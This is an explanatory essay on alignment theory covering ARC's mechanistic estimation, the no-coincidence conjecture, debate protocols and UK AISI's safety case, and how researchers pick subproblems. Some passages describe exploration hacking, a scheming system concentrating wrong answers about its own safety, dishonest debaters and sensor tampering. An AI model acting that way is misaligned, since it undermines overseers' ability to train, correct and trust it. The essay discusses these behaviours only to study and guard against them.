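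In 2026, one of ARC's researchers, writing for himself, described how the pieces should fit together. Developers monitor training, detect structure as it enters the network, and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. They combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Then they train the model to lower the estimate, even if no catastrophe has ever occurred in a test. The parts of this plan are at very different stages:

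| What the plan needs | How far it had got in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of network | Good results for wide networks with random weights |
| A way to detect structure and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real inputs, which have no known formula | Little work so far, but the open questions look well defined |
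| A precise account of what counts as good or catastrophic | Very little recent work; in the researcher's view, the most neglected part |
| Optionally, a way to notice outputs that look good for the wrong reasons | No mathematical conjecture yet |

### Random networks and small language models

The clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons, basic networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then replaces negative numbers with zero. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of such a network when its weights are random, without running it on any input. The method, cumulant propagation, starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate means, variances and higher-order relationships for the numbers in the first layer. It then uses those to do the same for the next layer.

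For a network of width n and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, ARC's algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. The results for rare events matter more for safety. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. ARC also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one, which worked, but no better than ordinary training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports further positive results on mathematical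 problems such as random logic formulas.

ARC's algorithm assumes that the numbers in each layer nearly follow a normal distribution, and it tracks the lowest-order departures from that. Trained networks are harder because training can make particular higher-order departures important, and the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to track.

An earlier experiment by Hilton and Gabriel Wu shows how far there is to go. They took language models with one to four layers and about a million parameters, and defined a catastrophe as the model's top prediction being one particular token. They chose tokens with between a one in 100,000 and a one in a billion chance of being the top prediction, allowed each method about as much computing as 100,000 runs, and checked the estimates against a billion samples. Their best method based on internal structure split each final internal state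 into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and recombined them, so that n runs provided n² combinations. It beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs that make the rare event likelier and then corrects for that bias. The comparison is weak evidence about deeper structural methods because, as Hilton acknowledged, this one used only the last layer.

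### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Entrants receive each network's weights and must estimate its average outputs within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithm to use no sampling.

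In the first main phase, however, which used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entrant, jamesrahenry, surveyed the published methods with a language model's help. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the gain from ARC's method, when it tracks relationships between up to three quantities, fell from a factor of 46 at a depth of 4 to 1.3 at a depth of 32. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated mean, and later layers do not damp it. Several of the best-documented entries instead ran the network on 66,048 evenly spread input directions, which cover the possibilities better than random ones.

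Structural methods were still useful as a supplement. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) records that one team used a calculation at the ninth layer to correct its sampled estimates, which cut the error by 17.6 per cent. The same team built a new purely mechanistic method. Its error at layer 32 was 77 per cent lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times the error obtained with evenly spread inputs. The survey covers only what entrants chose to publish, and no published method could explain the two highest-scoring entries, which disappeared from the leaderboard before the phase closed.

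For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to help methods like ARC's. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, so the outcome is not yet known, and AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the first phase's entries on unseen networks when it opened the second. A win for mechanistic methods would mostly confirm that they do well on wide networks. It would be weaker evidence about depth, where they have struggled, or about training. A loss could not refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that a good enough algorithm exists and is therefore useful for guiding research but hard to test.

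### The no-coincidence conjecture

All of this depends on the belief that surprising behaviour has a reason. If a network does something extremely unlikely according to a simple argument, ARC expects some structure in the network to explain it. No advice could make an estimator reliable for all networks if some of them misbehaved, or behaved well, without any short explanation.

In 2025, ARC turned this belief into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose input can always be worked out from their output. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2^n of them should do so. With n = 10 that is 1,024 inputs, and the chance of there being none is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445), so a circuit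 that has none must surely have some special structure.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a fast checking algorithm V, which reads a circuit and a short string of advice, and which meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with no such input, some advice makes V accept.
2. For at least 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

V is allowed to be wrong about a few circuits, just as a good heuristic argument is occasionally wrong. Requiring it to be right about every circuit would mean requiring short proofs, which most complexity theorists believe do not always exist.

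The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed the conjecture in 2025 among the theoretical problems it wants solved. A disproof would count against the most ambitious form of ARC's agenda, though trained networks might still have short explanations. A proof would show that explanations exist for one property of one kind of circuit, but not that anyone could find them.

### Obstacles to the plan

In 2025, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a sequence of posts about obstacles to ARC's agenda, and ARC refers readers to them. The posts cover searching for explanations, estimating low probabilities, and detecting anomalies. In its 2026 account, ARC says the posts came out before much of its present approach took shape, but it acknowledges serious difficulties in all three areas.

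The search for explanations may be hopeless if it starts from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. Structural analysis would fail on a network scrambled this way. ARC proposes to watch training and record the structure before anything can hide it. The plan is sensible but has no worked example yet, and the 2026 account says that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

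Estimating a low probability requires choosing which inputs to average over. If the distribution leaves out 2032, even a perfect estimator will miss the problem. Hilton answers that instead of writing a convincing article from 2032, developers can randomise the president's name and other details they are unsure of, so that some combination in the distribution would convince the model. The estimator might then detect that three neurons, each checking one detail, would together trigger the bad behaviour. Developers also have to learn what ordinary inputs look like from samples, which seems to break ARC's rule. The 2026 account's defence is that gradient descent may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped nature to do so. This is more convincing for weather data than for messages sent to an assistant, since some people write those messages specifically to make it misbehave.

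Real systems also act over many steps, call other programs and read the results. Hilton agreed with a questioner that the method would have to handle all of this, and that it sounds "kind of scarily ambitious".

Anomaly detection is meant to catch tricks like putting a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The 2026 account describes it as a potential solution to both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, but its author admits he cannot begin to say how it would work. ARC has mostly set it aside.

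### Debate

UK AISI's alignment team wants assurance to come from the training method rather than from inspecting the finished network. It looks for asymptotic guarantees, which hold in the limit of enough data and training. Its first target is honesty, since developers could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm. It has studied debate more than any other method.

In the original proposal, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published in 2018, two AI systems give competing answers to a question and take turns to argue. A human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Suppose one debater gives a false total for a ledger with a million entries. The opponent asks for ten subtotals. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, so the opponent picks that one and asks for ten smaller subtotals. After six rounds they reach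 a single entry. The judge can then catch the error by checking six short sums and comparing that entry with its receipt.

In the idealised version of debate, the judge can do any calculation that takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can confirm an answer that comes with a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be vastly larger than the class of problems whose answers can be confirmed with short proofs. The theorem is the main reason for thinking that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

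Debaters with limited computing power face the obfuscated arguments problem. In the ledger, the honest debater could calculate which subtotal was false. But suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If it picks a range at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and it must then search within that range. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a number that is not a factor, and will side with the dishonest debater.

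The honest debater could avoid losing here by presenting the quick test as its own argument, but in most subjects it would have no such alternative. UK AISI describes the general problem as one where a dishonest debater can produce in polynomial time an argument that an honest debater would need exponential time to refute. Honesty would then be a losing strategy, so training would not favour it.

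### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy that gives the two players different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then disputes the probability of one claim, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

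In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 0.999. The prover can pick a range and show that it contains no factor, but this reveals an error of only 0.001. To show that the estimates were badly wrong, she would have to know which range contained a factor. If the claims were independent, the chance that all 1,000 were true would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the estimates give no good reason to believe that the number is prime.

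The proof generalises this idea. The estimator only needs to give probabilities that a prover with similar computing power cannot tell from the truth. If the prover could regularly predict whether the estimates were too high or too low, the estimator could make the same prediction and correct them. Under the theorem, a dishonest prover cannot reliably win with an obfuscated argument, because the estimator has a good reply that requires a comparable amount of computing, while an honest prover can win with a true claim if her argument is stable.

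An argument is stable if slightly changing the probabilities of its parts barely changes the conclusion. A case that rests on several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but a proof with a thousand essential steps is not, because a doubt of 0.001 about each step is enough to undermine it. The protocol cannot distinguish such a proof from the liar's argument, so an honest prover may lose with it. UK AISI expects that most real chains of reasoning contain at least one unstable point. One proposed solution is to show that honest mistakes at such points do less damage than deliberate ones, but nobody has formalised this. The honest prover must also estimate probabilities accurately enough to know which claim to pursue.

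### What the safety case for debate assumes

A theorem about a game does not show that a trained system is safe. UK AISI has therefore sketched a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough to use. It depends on four claims:

| Claim | What could make it false |
| --- | --- |
| Training has taught the systems to play the game well | Training stops short of the best strategies, or a system deliberately avoids finding them |
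| Playing well means giving correct answers | The arguments are unstable, or the judges are consistently wrong about some subjects |
| The system behaves similarly in use | It meets situations that differ from those in training |
| Being correct most of the time is enough | The few wrong answers are the ones that do the damage |

The first claim is the weakest. The theorem describes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Learning theory gives conditions under which training comes close to an equilibrium, but only for convex problems, in which a learner that keeps improving cannot get stuck. Training a neural network is not a convex problem.

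A system might also prevent itself from learning. In "exploration hacking", a model avoids trying a strategy because it expects that training would reinforce it and so change the model. Training can then miss rare behaviour, just as testing can. If a debater tries an honest refutation once in a billion debates, and training lasts for ten million, there is only a 1 per cent chance that it will ever receive a reward for one. UK AISI suggests a partial test, in which developers freeze one player and continue to train the other against it. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing close to its best.

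The second claim depends on the people who settle the smallest questions. If their mistakes are random, adding more judges will help, but if they all share a mistake, a prover could steer debates towards it. In a discussion of the agenda, UK AISI's researchers proposed assuming that judges are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether reversing the answers to such a fraction could change the result and, if so, report the result as uncertain. This would still require an assumption about how often people are wrong.

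Continuing to train the system during use would support the third claim, but could not prevent the first mistake in a new situation. The fourth claim is false for some uses. The guarantees typically allow an error rate of ε. If ε is 0.001, a system that answers a million questions may get a thousand wrong. These errors might do little harm if they were scattered at random, but a scheming system could concentrate them in its answers about its own safety. Averaging many answers, so that no single one decides anything, would help with some jobs, but would not make the system safe for decisions in which one dishonest answer is enough to cause harm.

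### What each approach would establish

Mechanistic estimates and debate are attempts to prove quite different things:

| | Mechanistic estimation | Prover-estimator debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the guarantee | How often one particular model would cause a catastrophe | Which strategy wins in a training game |
| What developers need | The model's weights and a record of its training | Reliable judgements on small questions |
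| How it treats rare failures | Estimates their probability directly | Allows a small rate of them |
| Where "bad" gets its meaning | A catastrophe detector | Human judges |
| Proven so far | Faster estimates for wide random networks of fixed depth | Protection from obfuscated arguments, for stable arguments |
| Main gap | Trained networks | Whether training reaches the equilibrium |

Debate is closer to use, because developers could train today's models with an imperfect version of it and see how they behaved. But its guarantee applies to an ideal player, and testing cannot fully establish that a real system plays like one. ARC's method, if it worked, would apply to the real system, but it is much further from working, since no one has carried it out for even a small trained language model.

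ARC's approach and debate could in principle each supply part of what the other lacks. ARC needs a detector that a cleverer model cannot fool, and debate is a way to help weak judges evaluate strong systems. Debate needs evidence about the trained network's rare behaviour, which ARC hopes to estimate. UK AISI already treats one version of this, finding the situations that would bring out a model's bad behaviour, as a separate problem that researchers in other fields could take on. Combining the two approaches would still leave the largest assumption in each, because both depend on facts about what gradient descent builds that nobody can yet derive. A proof about random weights covers only the network before training, and training may never reach the equilibrium that a proof about debate describes.

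## Choosing: how a large problem is cut up and the pieces ranked

Proving that trained networks are safe is too large a problem for a small group to tackle directly. The group needs a subproblem that it can solve and whose solution would advance the larger problem, and a reason to start with that one. Theorists have several methods for finding subproblems but fewer for ranking them, and they disagree sharply about how much the chance of getting a result should count.

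### Proposal and counterexample

Paul Christiano starts from a complete proposal and looks for the place where it breaks. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, looks for training methods that avoid "egregious misalignment", by which he means a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposals work only if neural networks happen to learn or generalise in some convenient way. He wants one that works however those facts turn out, and that costs little enough for developers to use it. One plausible story of failure is therefore enough to reject a proposal. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

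1. Describe an ordinary training method that would produce a capable but possibly misaligned system.
2. Propose a change that is meant to keep the system aligned.
3. Tell a story in which the changed method still produces egregious misalignment, or makes the system uncompetitive.
4. Add detail until the story either contradicts something known about the world or looks as if it could happen.
5. If the story survives, repair or replace the proposal. If it does not, look for another story.

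The search can end well in two ways. Researchers may reach a precise proposal that nobody can break, which they should then build and test. Or they may combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment is impossible in some simple case.

Christiano's own examples show several rounds of making a proposal and finding how it could fail. The first proposal is much like the planner in the vault example, which searches for actions whose predicted footage people like, and it also fails if a plan can tamper with the cameras. The second, iterated amplification, gives the people judging the footage AI assistants that tell them what they have missed. But gradient descent might find a model whose method of predicting events no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running, cannot be divided into pieces for assistants to check.

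The third proposal is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined a model made of atoms, from which people could read off the camera data directly. Facts about how the atoms relate to anything people care about would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. He then noticed that this story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer. But the same difficulty arose when he replaced the atomic model with a less detailed one that was still unfamiliar. The remaining subproblem is how to connect such a model to human concepts, which is also the problem of the diamond in the vault.

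The method is fast, because imagining a failure takes less time than training a network. It also rules out remedies that might work in practice. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun's levels greatly improved the agent, but a worst-case theorist would reject that remedy once someone described another coincidence the designers had missed.

The rule for rejecting proposals is less strict than it sounds. In the discussion of the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked when a failure story is good enough to justify a new proposal. An early objection to iterated amplification was that it would struggle with translation if the people involved knew only one of the two languages. Christiano replied that he counts a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and that amplification had probably never been free of such stories. Even so, until mid-2017 he thought something like it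 might work without too many big changes. The researcher still has to judge whether to repair a proposal or start over when it fails. Cryptographers similarly began with stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and only later turned them into exact definitions of security, a step alignment theorists have not yet taken.

### Lifting the limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of agent foundations, found subproblems by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example with a great deal of computing power and very simple goals. If nobody could write the program even then, faster computers would not solve the problem.

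The standard precedent is computer chess. As *Unbounded analysis* describes, Claude Shannon's 1950 paper began with a program that would play perfectly by following every legal line of play to its end. The number of lines is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could search them all. Shannon then considered programs that would play imperfectly but need less computing.

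Applied to alignment, the method is to assume unlimited computing, try to write the program, and treat whatever prevents this as the subproblem. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, shows that unlimited computing would be enough for a certain kind of learning and planning. It does not show how to write a program that makes diamonds, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs and nothing in them is labelled "diamond". It also leaves open how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divides the work on reliable agents into realistic models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about more intelligent successors. It treats error tolerance and how to specify values separately.

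Logical uncertainty is doubt about something that follows from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. An agent with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit, so theorists who studied only such agents would miss this problem.

Computing power may also be the wrong limit to remove. *Problem relaxation as a tactic* describes its author's attempt to define how much "impact" an AI system has on the world. He realised that he did not know what impact was and stared at a whiteboard for an hour. Imagining infinite computing power did not help, so he imagined a perfect model of the world, and then a fully specified utility function. Adding assumptions one at a time is useful in itself, because the first one that makes a problem solvable shows where the difficulty was.

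A program that would work perfectly with unlimited computing power may also be a poor guide to a practical one. Exhaustive search is as easy to describe for Go as for chess, but strong Go programs needed neural networks that had learned to judge positions. In alignment, unlimited computing power would also give a system unlimited power to exploit any error in its goal, so a theorist who assumes it may be solving a harder problem than the one developers will face.

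### An obstacle that several approaches share

John Wentworth, who has published a research plan called *The Plan* and updated it over the years, looks for bottlenecks that many approaches share. The method is to list several approaches, write down what would have to be true for each to work, and look for a requirement that keeps recurring. Work on that requirement can be useful even if most of the approaches fail.

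Human concepts are the clearest case. A system that learns people's values needs some way to represent what they value. The reporter in the vault example must refer to the diamond rather than to what people believe about it. An agent whose only goal is to accept correction must distinguish informing people from manipulating them, and ARC's plan for estimating catastrophes needs a catastrophe detector. All four would benefit from a general method for finding a human concept inside a learned model, which Wentworth's work on natural latents aims to provide.

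Suppose four approaches all need the same result, and each would have a 5 per cent chance of success once that result was found. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one approach succeeded would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If all four also shared another obstacle, the probability could be as low as 5 per cent. Counting the approaches that need a result can therefore overstate its value unless the count also considers what else they depend on.

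Approaches that seem to share an obstacle may also face different ones. A method that locates the concept of a diamond in a network might not locate the concept of manipulation, which depends on what people understand and would accept on reflection. A theorist can check by writing out the exact theorem or tool each approach needs and comparing them.

### Gaps in a safety argument

The alignment team at UK AISI starts with the safety case, the argument a developer would eventually have to make that a finished system is safe. The team sketches this argument, marks the claims that nobody can yet support, and turns each gap into a question for an existing discipline.

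For example, the safety case for debate needs arguments that survive small doubts about their individual steps. Threshold theorems in computer science show how to turn an unstable computation into a stable one, so the team asks whether a similar theorem holds for arguments in ordinary language. A complexity theorist can start on this question without taking a view on superintelligence.

A good division also lets people work at the same time. If one group looks for inputs that would bring out a model's bad behaviour, interpretability researchers have a narrower target than decoding a whole network, and debate researchers can assume that the first group succeeds. UK AISI thinks that most of its listed questions are independent in this way, and that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. Its *Our priority research areas* therefore sorts the questions by discipline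 and advises readers to go straight to their own. It also warns that some fields have longer lists only because the team and its collaborators have spent more time on them.

All this depends on dividing the problem well. A specialist may prove exactly what the team asked for and find that the safety case has changed in the meantime. In the discussion of the agenda, one reader did not expect debate to work but was glad that many of its subproblems would be useful elsewhere. The same reader doubted that every gap can be turned into a definition and then a theorem. If a model of "systematic human error" is detailed enough, almost every error counts as systematic, and defining the term becomes as hard as the whole alignment problem.

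### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

These methods produce far more questions than anyone can work on. A common way of ranking them, which comes from people who compare charitable causes, multiplies three quantities:

| Criterion | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Importance | The good that comes from solving 1 per cent of the problem |
| Tractability | The percentage of the problem that gets solved when the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent |
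| Neglectedness | The percentage by which one more person increases the number of researchers |

The percentages cancel, and the product is the good that one more researcher would do. A sixth person increases a workforce of five by 20 per cent, but one more person in a field of 500 increases it by only 0.2 per cent. If the two problems were equally tractable in this sense, the larger field's problem would have to be a hundred times as important for the new researcher to do as much good there. The comparison fails if a problem needs some minimum number of people, or if only five work on it because there is nothing useful for a sixth to do.

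Estimates of neglectedness come from counting people. Arb Research, for example, estimates that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents work on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. That range alone changes the neglectedness score by a factor of five. The reviewers use only public information and say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write up as a paper. A neglected problem that nobody has managed to state clearly would not appear in such a survey.

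Estimates of tractability are mostly personal judgements. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and attributed the higher figure largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One of his better arguments is that researchers in mathematics and computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they cannot. But he also remarks that academics typically pick problems for their tractability, so their past success rate would overstate the odds for a problem picked for its importance. UK AISI gives more specific reasons for starting with honesty. It is relatively easy to define, people can sometimes verify it, and several other agendas already aim at something close to it.

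Importance is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends on how a catastrophe would happen and whether developers would use the solution. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* asks what research people can do today that developers will find useful for making future systems safe. To answer this, Anthropic asked members of its alignment team which problems they thought were important and sorted the replies into categories. A developer knows better than outsiders what research it could use, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer and may undervalue work whose main result would be a reason to stop development.

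MIRI filtered problems by tractability and lack of crowding instead of multiplying scores. A filter like this excludes every problem on which nobody can do productive mathematics today, even if the problem is important enough that multiplying scores would have kept it.

The surest way to improve an estimate of tractability is to try the problem for a while. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how structural-biology laboratories allocate their effort, found by simulation that the laboratories' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored uncertain options. Those laboratories can tell whether they have determined a molecule's structure, but an alignment theorist gets an equally clear answer only from subproblems with a definite end, such as a proof or a counterexample.

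### Which step to do first

Once a group has chosen a subproblem, it must decide where to begin. Suppose that a project has two steps, A and B, that both must succeed. They take t_A and t_B weeks and succeed with probabilities p_A and p_B. The group learns whether a step has worked when it finishes, and abandons the project after a failure. The expected time is

A first: t_A + p_A · t_B

B first: t_B + p_B · t_A

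Doing A first is quicker on average if t_A + p_A · t_B < t_B + p_B · t_A. Collecting the terms in t_A on one side and those in t_B on the other gives t_A(1 − p_B) < t_B(1 − p_A), or

(1 − p_A) / t_A > (1 − p_B) / t_B

So the group should start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per week. The same rule sorts any number of steps, because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change the chance of reaching them or of getting past both. The group can therefore keep swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order until all the steps are sorted.

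A project might need two steps to succeed, one that takes four weeks and has a 90 per cent chance of success and one that takes a week and has a 50 per cent chance. If the group stops when the first step fails, starting with the long step takes 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks on average, and starting with the short one takes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0 weeks. The project has a 45 per cent chance of success in either order, so a group that kept taking up projects like this would get a success about every 10.9 weeks if it started with the long step and about every 6.7 weeks if it started with the short one.

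People often start with whichever step is easiest, quickest or most worrying, and none of these habits is the same as the rule. Suppose a group wants to test a theory on a trained network:

| Step | Weeks | Chance of success | Chance of failure per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get the network's training records from its developer | 2 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Prove the main lemma | 4 | 40% | 0.15 |
| Adapt existing software | 1 | 98% | 0.02 |

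The order in the table takes 4.6 weeks on average. A group that starts with the lemma, because it is the most likely to fail, and then asks for the records takes 5.0 weeks. A group that starts with the software, because it is quick and nearly certain to work, and does the lemma last takes 5.3 weeks.

Nobody knows such probabilities to the nearest per cent, but rough estimates are often enough to decide the order of the steps. In the two-step example, the order would change only if the one-week step were more than 97.5 per cent likely to succeed.

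Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends the same principle in a more general form, which is to do first whatever is most informative per unit of time. He gives two ways to measure this, one based on the time a group can expect to save and the other on how often failures arrive. The second matters because many failures become obvious halfway through. If a step is equally likely to fail in each remaining week, its failure rate is

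r = −ln(p) / t

and the step with the highest r should come first. Consider a one-week step with an 80 per cent chance of success and a five-week step with a 25 per cent chance. If failures appear only at the end, the short step should come first, because 0.20 is more than 0.15. If they can appear at any time, the rates are 0.22 and 0.28, so the long one should. The general rule behind both calculations is to divide the chance of failure by the time the group expects to spend on the step, including the times when it stops early.

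Groups therefore benefit from finding failures sooner. Suppose a proof would take 26 weeks and has a 30 per cent chance of working, and that a week on small cases would expose half of the failures. The group would then spend an average of 1 + 0.65 × 26 = 17.9 weeks instead of 26. Christiano's failure stories serve the same purpose for whole training methods, since a few days of argument can save a year of building something that could not have worked.

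The rule is reversed when the items are alternatives and one success is enough. The group should then begin with the item that has the highest chance of success per week, p/t. This applies to a researcher choosing among several possible proofs of a lemma, while the original rule applies to one whose plan needs three separate lemmas. The formulas also assume that one step's result gives no information about the next. If a lemma's failure would help the group find a better theory, counting only the weeks saved undervalues the attempt.

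### Easy problems and important ones

Starting with the parts most likely to fail is sensible within a project, but a researcher who does this for a whole career may have nothing to show for years. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) accuses most AI safety researchers of avoiding this approach and working on easy problems instead of "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". It compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

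Wentworth offers two explanations. The first is selection. In his hypothetical example, Alice spends several months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small results, and gets more funding. The second is that individual researchers flinch from hard problems. Carol, also hypothetical, realises that a system might tamper with every sensor she relies on, sees no way to begin, turns to an easier version of the problem, and then finds a reason why solving it will help. Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs for much of this, and would rather recruit people with roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist.

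The selection argument is a strong explanation of why a field fills with people working on easy problems, but it does not show that they have chosen badly. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem, where 5 per cent get a visible result each year, and another 100 start on an easy one, where 60 per cent do. If funders keep only those with results each year, after two years 36 people will be left on the easy problem and probably none on the hard one. These numbers would be the same if the easy problem were the important one. Wentworth accepts that the easy work could still be right, but he assumes it is not and refers readers to other essays for the arguments.

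Some of Wentworth's supporting claims held up poorly. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, someone reporting on MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, replied that undergraduates made up only about 20 per cent of participants in its last four or so rounds and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Others objected to his example, arguing that no theorem rules out debate or eliciting latent knowledge, and that people give up on methods at the first apparent obstacle. A later review of the essay said that much of what he condemns is correct prioritisation by tractability.

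The most damaging reply to his comparison is that persisting with hard problems can also go wrong. Theorists' lists of the "core hard problems" differ, so many theorists must be wrong about what is hard, and a researcher who persists may spend ten years on a problem that does not matter. The participant who made this point guessed that such persistence had done as much damage as choosing problems because they are easy to work on, though no one has measured either. Funders could discourage researchers from choosing easy problems by paying for years of work without results, but this would also make misplaced persistence worse.

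### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has a different objection to working on tractable problems: solving them can do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so would probably not allow a system to be deployed while the problem seemed unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may allow deployment without a solution. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. He concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

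The argument depends on whether leaders would wait for a legible problem to be solved before using a system. Suppose that a system will be powerful enough to use in four years, and that researchers will solve the legible problem in six years, or in four with extra help. An illegible problem has a 10 per cent chance of being solved in each year that it remains open. If leaders wait for the legible solution, the extra help brings the system into use two years earlier, which reduces the chance of solving the illegible problem in time from 47 to 34 per cent. If they would not wait, the system goes into use after four years anyway, and the extra help means that the legible problem is solved by then.

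So whether work on legible problems helps or harms depends on whether leaders would delay deployment until those problems were solved. One commenter doubted they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The contract is evidence that an embarrassing failure need not put off a customer, but it is much weaker evidence about how leaders would respond to a failure they believed could kill people. Dai answered that the argument still holds if one replaces legible problems with those that would really delay deployment. That keeps the argument valid, but a researcher choosing a project would then have to predict which problems would delay deployment.

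Dai himself mentions a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that even if aligning today's models is a legible problem, people may need to learn how to do it before they can align much stronger ones. In the comments, Wentworth worried less about lost time than about legible progress making illegible problems worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. The camera story illustrates how that could happen, since training on people's approval removes visible faults and can reward invisible ones.

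Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples, including people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before anyone relies on them for safety research. One commenter suspected that people neglect many such problems for good reason. Obscurity is not evidence of importance, and a researcher who treated it as such could defend almost any project. The same commenter argued that if a system accepts correction, people can leave most of the philosophy until later. Dai worries about who would do the correcting, and with what values.

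### Feedback from real systems

The main argument against working on important but intractable problems is that long arguments go wrong unless something outside them exposes the mistakes. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds", and thought the field had waited too long to experiment on real models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, so progress in alignment will probably come the same way.

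The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because developers who were making models more capable could see when a trick had failed, while someone trying to make a model honest may not be able to. Another participant challenged the critics to make their own well-grounded predictions about superintelligent systems, and expected them to fall back on the analogies and theorems they had dismissed. This reply does not restore confidence in the theory, because if both sides have only analogies, neither deserves much confidence.

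The record of particular ideas is better evidence, and it supports neither side entirely. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described how a trained system could competently pursue the wrong goal, two years before experiments with CoinRun showed trained agents doing so. An experimenter without the theory might have classed those agents as ordinary failures to generalise. In debate, by contrast, the original theorem suggested that honesty would win, but according to UK AISI, experiments revealed the obfuscated arguments problem. Theorists then designed a new protocol to address it. This also counts against using debate as the example of work that leads nowhere, since a small, tangible result of Bob's kind exposed a flaw in the theory.

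Experiments on current models cannot directly show how a much more capable system would behave, but they can test the premises of an argument about such a system. UK AISI describes three ways to do this, including "sandwiching", in which people who lack some expertise supervise a model and experts then check how well they did. UK AISI warns that tasks people can check may be unusually easy to align. Another way is to argue from theory that a method will keep working beyond human ability, then test only the argument's assumptions. For instance, researchers can change a few probabilities in real debates to see whether the conclusions are stable, without needing a superhuman debater.

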